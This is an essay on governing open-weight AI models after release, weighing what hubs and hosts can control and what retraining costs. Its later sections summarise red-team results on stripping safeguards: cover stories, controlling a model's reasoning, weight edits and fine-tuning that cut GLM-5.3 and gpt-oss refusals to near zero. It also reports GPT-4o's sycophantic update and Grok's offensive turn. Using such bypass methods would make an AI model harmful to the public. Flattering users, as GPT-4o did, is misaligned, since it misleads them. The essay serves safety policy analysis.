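# Governing open-weight models after release: what distributors can do, and whether control requires the capacity to train

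## Open-weight models and who handles them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, change it and pass it on. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic with Claude or OpenAI with GPT-6, keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets the public send requests to the model. Of the 96 models that the analyst firm RedMonk tracks, 51% are open in some fashion, according to its *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

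Publishing a model's weights shifts much of the practical power over it away from the developer. Some of that power goes to whoever downloads the files, and some goes to businesses that host models for download or run them for customers who lack the hardware. It is unclear how much those businesses can do with it, or how much an organisation can do with a model it could not have trained itself.

### What weights are and how training produces them

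Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results to the next, and the last layer gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

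In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to shape, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages of training. The first is pretraining. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and for a language model each example poses the same exercise: given this text, predict what follows. The training software scores the error, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next, and then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

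new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

This training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which encodes a great deal of knowledge and continues text fluently but does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests.

Post-training supplies those habits. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or let it produce answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). The rewards may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of human labour. A developer can also post-train the same base more than once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, is a post-trained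 version of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

Both stages of training adjust the same weights, which causes much of the difficulty of governing open-weight models. A model's tendency to refuse to explain how to make a weapon is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and grammar. Anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency by training the model further on other examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

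Other safeguards are not part of the weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the developer's system, so they have to build their own filters or do without.

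Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing models, shows what a downloader gets. It has the weight files, some code that the model needs in order to run, a licence that Moonshot wrote for this model, and a "model card", or page of documentation. It also gives short commands for loading the model with common free software. Releases of this kind normally leave out the training data and training code, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot reproduce a model from scratch without them. A fully open model, such as the language model Apertus from Swiss public research institutions, includes the weights, training data and training code. Many people call both kinds "open source", but Özcan and colleagues object that the phrase often overstates how much a developer has disclosed.

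### One model's route to its users

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published on 23 October 2026, reported that Moonshot had first offered the model that day through its own API and had promised to release the weights by 4 November. An API lets other people's software send requests to a model. For those twelve days, anyone who wanted the model had to use it on Moonshot's terms. The company held the weights, training data and training code, could see the requests that reached its servers, and could change or withdraw the service at any time.

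The weights were published on Hugging Face on 4 November, and other people began to obtain copies. A hub such as Hugging Face hosts model files and their documentation. The hub's operator can see who uploads a model, how often it is downloaded, and which modified versions people upload, but not what happens on a downloader's machine.

If a hospital's engineers download the model and train it further on medical notes, they become modifiers. They then hold a complete copy of the original, their own data and a new set of weights. Moonshot cannot learn that the new version exists unless they publish or mention it.

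Most organisations would rather pay a host to run such a model than run it themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI capabilities, lists test results for earlier Kimi models under the names of two American hosts, Fireworks and Together. Because a host runs the model on its own servers, it is technically able to record, filter or refuse every request and answer. It also knows which customer account each request comes from.

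The host's customer is often a company that builds an application, such as a tutoring service. It has an account key from the host and its own software, which includes the user interface, the standing instructions to the model and perhaps a library of documents, but it does not hold the weights. It sees what its users type. The users see the model's answers, but may have no way of telling which model wrote them or whether somebody modified that model along the way.

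One party can fill several of these roles. Moonshot is both a developer and a host, and a person who runs a small model on a laptop is host, application builder and user at once, with nobody else observing the use. This is rarely practical with the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. 问舟 (2026) observed in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that an ordinary computer with a consumer graphics card has practically no chance of running it. Most people who use the biggest open models therefore rely on a separate host. Smaller models can run without one, and they improve quickly. According to an August 2025 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI systems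 within a year or less.

### Why publication is permanent

A published model is a set of files, and every download makes another complete copy. If the developer or the hub deletes the original, the other copies still work, and their owners can upload them again under another name or on another site. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of misuse or shut the model down, but a developer can do none of this to a copy that somebody else is running.

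A local copy also does not send reports back to its developer. The weights are numbers, and the user controls the program that computes with them. Moonshot's Hugging Face page gives a single command that starts a server on the user's own machine, and the sample request goes to "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself. Once the files are downloaded, the machine needs no internet connection. A developer could in principle hide a reporting routine in the code that accompanies the weights, but the user can read that code, delete the routine or disconnect the machine. If Moonshot found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could publish a repaired version, but users would decide whether to switch.

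### How close the open models are, and who makes them

The permanence of a release matters more because open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

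The gap was also longer in cybersecurity as of October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), which puts it six to seven months behind. The leading closed models by then scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The figure may also already be out of date, because the comparison came out before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. In the summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had used its own tests and found a similar gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its earlier evaluations.

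The answer also depends on what counts as good. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions with AI agents. Three to seven months is a fair summary for late 2026, though a model can match a rival's test score and still be less useful on a long job.

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies have mostly released smaller ones, such as Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite, though Nvidia has published larger models and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Developers have different reasons for giving away something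 so expensive. Nvidia wants to sell chips, IBM sells consulting and Alibaba sells cloud computing, while the Chinese state subsidises several developers through an $8 billion fund. RedMonk doubts that all of this will last, and some developers have already changed their minds about releasing weights. OpenAI eventually opened GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025.

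### What open release brings, good and bad

According to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People who download an open-weight model avoid that expense and can fix weaknesses the developer neglected. Bengio and colleagues also note that current systems do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. Speakers of such a language can train an open-weight model further without asking permission. Organisations can run the model on their own machines and keep confidential records there. Researchers can examine and alter the model's internals, which a closed developer's API rarely allows. Open-weight models can also help with defence against attacks. RedMonk reports that when Hugging Face was attacked in 2026, safeguards on leading closed models blocked its requests for help, so it defended itself with an open-weight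 GLM model.

The same freedom creates risks. Bengio and colleagues document the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery, though they concede that there is little systematic data on how common these harms are. They also document its use in cyberattacks by criminals and state-linked groups, and report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These safeguards are weakest when the weights are public, because a malicious user can remove the filters, train away the refusals and, as Zhang stresses, do both in secret. Özcan and colleagues cite evidence that well-meaning users also sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it for a harmless purpose. Open-weight models might also help a determined attacker exploit software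 flaws. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. It is harder to say how much any one release adds to the danger, because that depends on what attackers could already do with existing models and tools.

By the time such harms appear, the developer no longer controls the copies, and only others in the chain can act. These include the distributors, which are the hubs that pass a model on as files and the hosts that offer it as a service. Can they still govern the model? And does controlling what a model does and who uses it require the ability to train one?

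## What governing and controlling a model mean

People debating open-weight models use "control" to mean several different abilities. A company can have one without the others, so it helps to distinguish them before asking who has each one.

### Four kinds of control

Control over a model's behaviour is the ability to determine how it responds to a request, including whether it answers, what information it can draw on and how the reply is worded. Control over use is the ability to decide who may use the model and for what. Control over availability is the ability to decide whether people can get the model, and to take it away again. Control over future versions is the ability to decide what the next model will be like and on what terms people will get it.

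A hospital that has adapted Kimi K3.1 Pro can change how its copy behaves and choose which staff may use it, and Moonshot cannot take the copy away. But the hospital has no say in what Moonshot builds next or whether Moonshot publishes those weights too. Developers do change their minds about publishing weights. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, recounts that Alibaba kept its flagship Max models closed from late 2025 while it released smaller ones, then announced in July 2026 that it would publish a new flagship's weights. Organisations that had built on Alibaba's earlier models had no say in either decision.

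Customers of a closed model can lose access to it overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers had decided for themselves what to use the models for, but for almost three weeks they could not use them at all. If the weights of Fable 5 had been public, the same order could have shut down Anthropic's service, but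 other people's copies would have kept running.

### Governing and responsibility

Governing a model means setting rules for what other people do with it and having some way to enforce them. It does not require control over everything those people do. A city governs traffic with speed limits and fines, even though drivers steer their own cars. Someone can also have nearly complete control over a copy of a model without governing anyone, for example by running a small model on a laptop.

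Responsibility concerns who should answer for harm, and a company can assign it without gaining any control. NVIDIA, for example, distributes *gpt-oss-120b*, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained. On the model's page, NVIDIA states that it neither owns nor developed the model and that users are responsible for using it lawfully. That notice may matter in a lawsuit, but it does not help NVIDIA find out what anyone does with the files.

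In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the free website-building software Drupal, argues that when an AI model causes harm, whoever controlled the relevant choice should answer for it. People, not the model, decide which data it can reach and whether it may act without approval, and they make those choices at different points. A developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A hub controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files, and any restrictions on access. The company that builds a product controls which tools and data the model can use, which actions need a person's approval, and what the product logs. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the model. Several of these parties may be responsible for the same incident, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it.

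Buytaert compares this with road safety. Governments set standards for car makers, test drivers separately, and license bars. In many American states, a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later injures somebody. The bar can't supervise customers after they leave, but it can be liable because the bartender could see that the customer was drunk and could have refused to serve another drink.

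One worry about this principle is that a company could avoid responsibility by giving up control. It might publish dangerous weights and then say, truthfully, that it has no influence over what people do with them. Buytaert answers that the developer did control the release, which for a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. Even so, he would let a government block publication only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He asks fairly little of distributors, who should keep track of where a model came from and make sure that nobody has tampered with the files.

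Applying the principle requires knowing who controls what, so the principle alone cannot establish whether a hub controls enough to be worth regulating.

### The argument that distributors cannot govern

The sceptical view of distributors rests on three premises:

1. Governing a model requires enforcing rules about it.
2. Enforcing rules requires being able to recall, watch or alter the copies that people use.
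3. Once people have downloaded a model, its distributor can do none of these things to their copies.

If all three are true, distributors cannot govern the models they pass on.

The claim about downloaded copies is the best supported. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that filters, refusal training and central monitoring become unreliable once the weights are public. They add that it is hard to tell who introduced a harmful behaviour after several parties in different countries have modified a model in turn.

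According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open weights riskier than closed ones because they lack safeguards and nobody can recall them. He does not conclude that governments should ban them. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Ferrari lists measures that governments took against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, none of which affected people who run its weights on their own hardware. Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app, Italy's regulator blocked the company from processing Italians' data, and Australia and several US agencies barred the app from official devices. All of them were worried that the app sends what people type to servers in China. People who run the weights themselves send nothing to those servers.

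It is much less clear that enforcement requires access to the copies. A pharmacist cannot recall tablets or monitor their use after a sale, but pharmacy rules still have an effect because the pharmacist asks for a prescription, keeps a record and can turn away a suspicious customer. Some people forge prescriptions or buy from dealers, but the rules make a dangerous drug more expensive, slower or riskier to obtain, so many people who might have misused it don't try. A hub could similarly make a model harder to obtain by refusing to list it, removing its listing, or asking people to identify themselves before they download it.

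Somebody who gets one copy of a model can copy it for the whole country, unlike somebody who gets one box of tablets with a forged prescription. A shop that sells software is therefore a closer comparison. It can refuse to stock a program for breaking into bank accounts, but if one customer obtains the program elsewhere and gives away copies, the refusal affects only people who find those copies harder to locate or trust, which may still be a lot of people. Ferrari notes that someone can tamper with or poison weights at any point after release, so a person who downloads them from an obscure site takes a risk that a well-run hub would reduce.

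How well a rule works depends largely on whom it is meant to stop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users don't modify the weights and rely on ready-made tools and published tricks. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine. Professional teams can retrain and re-engineer it more thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's. Making downloads inconvenient might deter many ordinary users but would hardly hinder well-resourced actors. However, Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and upload the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

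This weakens the hope that technical difficulty will protect the public. It also gives hubs a role, since ordinary users have to find the altered version somewhere and a large hub is the obvious place to look. Whether hubs take such versions down, and whether they stay down, are empirical questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) defends partial measures on similar grounds. It accepts that nobody can reverse an open release, but argues that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a harmful model. It also considers removable filters worth providing because they protect people from accidents and hinder unsophisticated abusers.

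I suspect that much of the disagreement is really about the word "enforcement".

In the everyday sense, enforcing a rule means making violations harder, rarer or more likely to be discovered, and a distributor can do some of this without access to any downloaded copy. A distributor would need control over every copy only if enforcement meant ensuring that nobody breaks the rule, and by that standard no government enforces its laws against theft. The argument works only if "enforcement" has its everyday meaning in the first premise and the stricter one in the second. It still supports a narrower conclusion, that a hub cannot control how a downloaded copy behaves or what its owner does with it.

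The argument also does not cover copies that never leave the distributor. A host, which sends out answers instead of files, can still filter requests or stop offering the model. The best reply is that a customer turned away by one host can go to another, or rent hardware and run the weights privately. No host has as much control over an open-weight model as Anthropic had over Fable 5. A host can govern its own service, and how much that matters depends on how many people could do without that service.

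Tse and colleagues are among the most optimistic about distributors. They wrote their framework, published in November 2026, for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They agree that after release, a developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or reverse the release. In their view, these tasks pass to distribution platforms and the organisations that deploy the model, which they call "the main remaining levers". They sort planned releases into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model in full. A yellow-zone model is tolerable only if both the developer and the hosting platforms take steps to reduce the risk, and the developer should release it in stages or restrict access. Developers should hold back a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, only the wider community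 of platforms, deployers and defenders can respond.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and controlled who used the model until it published the weights. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

Z.ai has an interest in this position because it publishes weights and benefits if others do the work of monitoring them. But Tse and colleagues also ask a good deal of developers, including filtering hazardous material out of the training data and testing what an attacker could get out of the model. A bigger problem is that they often group hubs and hosts together as "platforms", although a host can monitor use and a hub can at most check who is downloading. They concede that restrictions on an original model do not reliably carry over when people upload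 modified versions. They also acknowledge that people can, with some effort, defeat methods for tracing a modified model back to its source, but they say these methods "raise the cost of anonymous misuse". This is the same reasoning as the pharmacy argument, and it seems about right for hubs.

### The argument that control requires training

A separate argument concerns everyone who uses a model that somebody else made:

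1. A model's weights fix its behaviour.
2. Only training changes the weights.
3. So anyone who cannot train a model lacks control over it.

This view has some merit. Ferrari attributes a model's censorship or manipulation to "whoever chose the data and the content rules" during training. A column by the analyst firm theCUBE Research makes the same point, though with little evidence, saying that people who download weights get "the finished brain" without "the upbringing". The strongest version comes from a 2024 article in *Nature* by David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. According to Voss's summary in a blog post, the article argues that a model consisting of little more than downloadable weights on restrictive terms is better regarded as closed, and that hardly anyone else could train such a model from scratch.

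Many companies that use open-weight models see them as a source of control. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories say open weights can give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". They stress that startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch".

One objection is that weights alone do not determine behaviour. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) divides an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application, and human labour. Different parties may control different components, and each component can be more or less open, so calling a whole system "open" or "closed" is misleading. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 but not its training data, and it required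 companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a special licence. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret but publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with each user's request.

Several of these components affect behaviour while the weights stay the same. In 2025 xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Nobel and colleagues add that two products with identical weights can behave very differently because the software around them determines which documents the model can consult, which tools it can use and which answers a filter stops. In Buytaert's example, a coding assistant writes a command to change a database, and whether the command runs depends on the permissions people have given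 the assistant. An organisation with no machine-learning staff can set those permissions and so control what the model can do to its database.

The strongest argument that control requires the capacity to train is that prompts, filters and permissions all work on a model somebody else has already formed. They can steer or block an unwanted tendency, but the tendency is still there and may reappear when a filter misses something. An organisation is also unlikely to write a filter for a problem it does not know about. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing it afterwards is difficult. Whoever chose the pretraining data therefore had an influence that later users cannot fully match. This supports the weaker claim that people who cannot train have less control over a model's behaviour, and less certainty about it, than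 people who can.

The word "training" is also ambiguous, since it covers both brief fine-tuning on one machine and months of pretraining in a large data centre. If it includes fine-tuning, many organisations can train, so the conclusion applies to few organisations. If it means only building a model from scratch, the conclusion applies to almost everyone, but it is false that only training changes the weights, because fine-tuning changes them as well. Engineers can even change weights without any training, for instance by merging two models or editing particular values directly. Experiments are needed to determine how much control an organisation gains at each level of effort.

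The argument is only about a model's behaviour, so it does not show that an organisation needs to train a model in order to decide who uses it or whether it remains available.

### Why being able to train is not enough

Two models from OpenAI show that a company can be very good at training and still lack control. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

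OpenAI had not intended this. Its engineers had made several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well in standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers felt that it was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Even the organisation that trains a model can therefore fail to get the behaviour it wants.

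OpenAI could, however, fix the problem quickly. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it says dealt with much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Neither step required new training. OpenAI could take both because it decided which weights and instructions ChatGPT used.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Before the release, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and concluded that the result still fell short of its threshold for high biological, chemical or cyber risk.

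Casper and colleagues compare the two releases. When they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page there, the model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so people can use it without OpenAI's machines. If OpenAI discovered a fault like GPT-4o's in it, the company could publish a better version but could not make anyone delete the old one. The two cases differ in many ways, but OpenAI had trained both models and could have retrained either. It could withdraw only GPT-4o, because it ran that service, while other people had copies of gpt-oss-120b.

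Hubs have little control over a model once others have downloaded it, and being able to train models would not change that. Even if Hugging Face built a laboratory as good as OpenAI's, it could not remove a file from somebody else's disk. A host that has never trained a model, however, can stop serving one immediately. The US Commerce Department had trained neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, yet it cut off every customer's access to both with a single letter.

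## How much training it takes to change a released model

Whether control requires the ability to train depends on how much training one means. Someone with a model's weights might do no training, fine-tune the model lightly, redo its post-training, continue its pretraining, or build a new model from scratch. These options cost anywhere from almost nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cheap ones change a model more than one might expect.

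### Five levels of capacity

An organisation that does no training can still use instructions, filters and tool permissions, which leave the weights unchanged. These add little to the cost of running the model, so anyone who can run a model or rent access to one can afford them.

Light fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a small set of examples, perhaps a few hundred to a few tens of thousands. It can change the model's tone, the format of its answers, its skill at a narrow task and how readily it refuses requests. Many people save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Light fine-tuning may cost a few dollars for a small model and a few thousand for a very large one, so most companies and many hobbyists can afford it.

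Full post-training repeats the whole second stage of training, including large-scale reinforcement learning, and can add skills as well as change habits. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much difference it can make. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built the model on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and attributes all the gains to more reinforcement learning and new practice environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that Z.ai specifically let the model practise cyber tasks. Anthropic later set both models 100 tasks that involved seizing control of open-source software. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, scored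 6%.

Few organisations could do the same. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could post-train a model but not build one. This attacker had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, expertise in machine learning and good software for reinforcement learning, and could collect specialised data. That description fits AI companies and governments but not a typical hospital.

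Continued pretraining trains a model further on its original task of predicting the next token (a word or word fragment), using billions of tokens of new text. It can teach the model a language or technical field that was scarce in its original data. Whoever does this has to find that much good text, usually mixes in older material so that the model keeps its existing abilities, and then has to post-train the model again. A national research institute or a large company can afford this. The computing for a mid-sized model may cost only tens of thousands of dollars, though the data and staff can easily cost more.

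An organisation can choose all of a model's training data only if it trains the model from scratch. For a leading model, this is so expensive that only a handful of companies and perhaps some states can do it. Small models are much cheaper to train, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several for a single experiment in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Estimating the computing

Engineers often estimate how much computing a training run needs with a simple approximation:

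operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. Predicting a token takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more per weight.

Take an invented model with 30 billion parameters, which its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations

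Now suppose that someone fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, or about 100 novels:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuning takes about 1.5 million times less computing. The model is the same size in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the amount of text.

To turn operations into money, assume that one specialised chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

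| Job on the invented model | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 10 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 1.25 | $2.50 |
| Continued pretraining | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.9 million | $3.75 million |

These figures cover one successful run. They exclude salaries, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a big run, which is one reason leading developers spend so much more. They also don't account for memory: the invented model's weights take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training usually requires storing several more numbers for every weight, so the $2.50 job would not fit on an ordinary laptop.

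The approximation also fits some models and methods better than others. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so the calculation should count only that fraction. Very long documents need extra computation because the model compares each token with the ones before it. The approximation fits reinforcement learning worst. The model has to generate many answers before they can be scored, and the formula leaves out that work, so the table has no row for full post-training.

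The amount of computing used to modify a model does not predict how much the model will change. Ten million tokens might be far too few to teach it Icelandic but far more than enough to stop it refusing requests. This is a problem for any rule based on computing, including the European threshold for deciding when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties.

### How easily a model loses its refusals

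*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on refusals. It reports tests of three ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated scenarios. Telling the model it was in a security exercise worked in 64% of trials. Controlling the model's written reasoning, which anyone running the weights can do, worked in 92%. Editing the weights to remove the refusals worked every time.

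According to Vonk, the edit took about 2,200 chip-hours, or $4,400. The original model had refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. The edited one refused between 2% and 12%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic thinks a team that had done this before would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200, so most of the spending seems to have gone toward learning how to do it. Most people would have to pay even less than $1,200, because modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release.

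Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals were part of the released weights, and Anthropic removed them.

Fasano and colleagues say that these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards in place. That comparison partly reflects a difference in access. Claude refused when the testers tried the cover story, but its users can't attempt the other two methods because Anthropic keeps the weights and does not let customers write the model's reasoning. Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and gains if people conclude that closed models are safer.

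OpenAI's researchers reached much the same result in 2025, though the company had the opposite incentive because it was preparing to publish gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues used further reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while keeping its performance on difficult science questions. The finding is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of Anthropic's commercial interests.

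To explain why refusals are so fragile, O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves. A little more training can then bring those abilities back.

Additional training can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one intends it to. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on medical notes, the software adjusts the weights only to predict the notes better, so the model may stop refusing harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested "circuit breaking", a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. An organisation that fine-tunes a model therefore cannot assume that the developer's safety results still hold for its own version.

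Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and attackers have little reason to announce which model they used.

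### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A refusal hides knowledge that the model still has. A developer could instead try to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge by removing the relevant documents before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of this idea. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data filtering, and compared them with a model trained on unfiltered text.

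The researchers wanted to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, and measured that knowledge with expert-written questions that were relevant to the danger but not hazardous themselves. Their filter first searched every document for words on a list of suspicious terms, and passed about 92% of the documents. It then used a small language model to classify whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subject. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

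The test of the models' knowledge was multiple choice with four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that gave the model one answer at a time to rate. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

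Researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the forbidden subject. The filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject.

This is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour, and used about 1/1,800 of the computing that went into training the model. The experiment shows that $70 was not enough, but whether $7,000 would be is unknown. An attacker would also need suitable texts, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

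A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and found that the filtered models answered well when they could read the paper's abstract first. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated every defence they tried. They note that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much. Still, experts are better than novices at searching for technical information, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less dangerous than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

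The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' knowledge of the subject. The researchers suspect that even the false papers taught the models the vocabulary of biology and so helped them guess.

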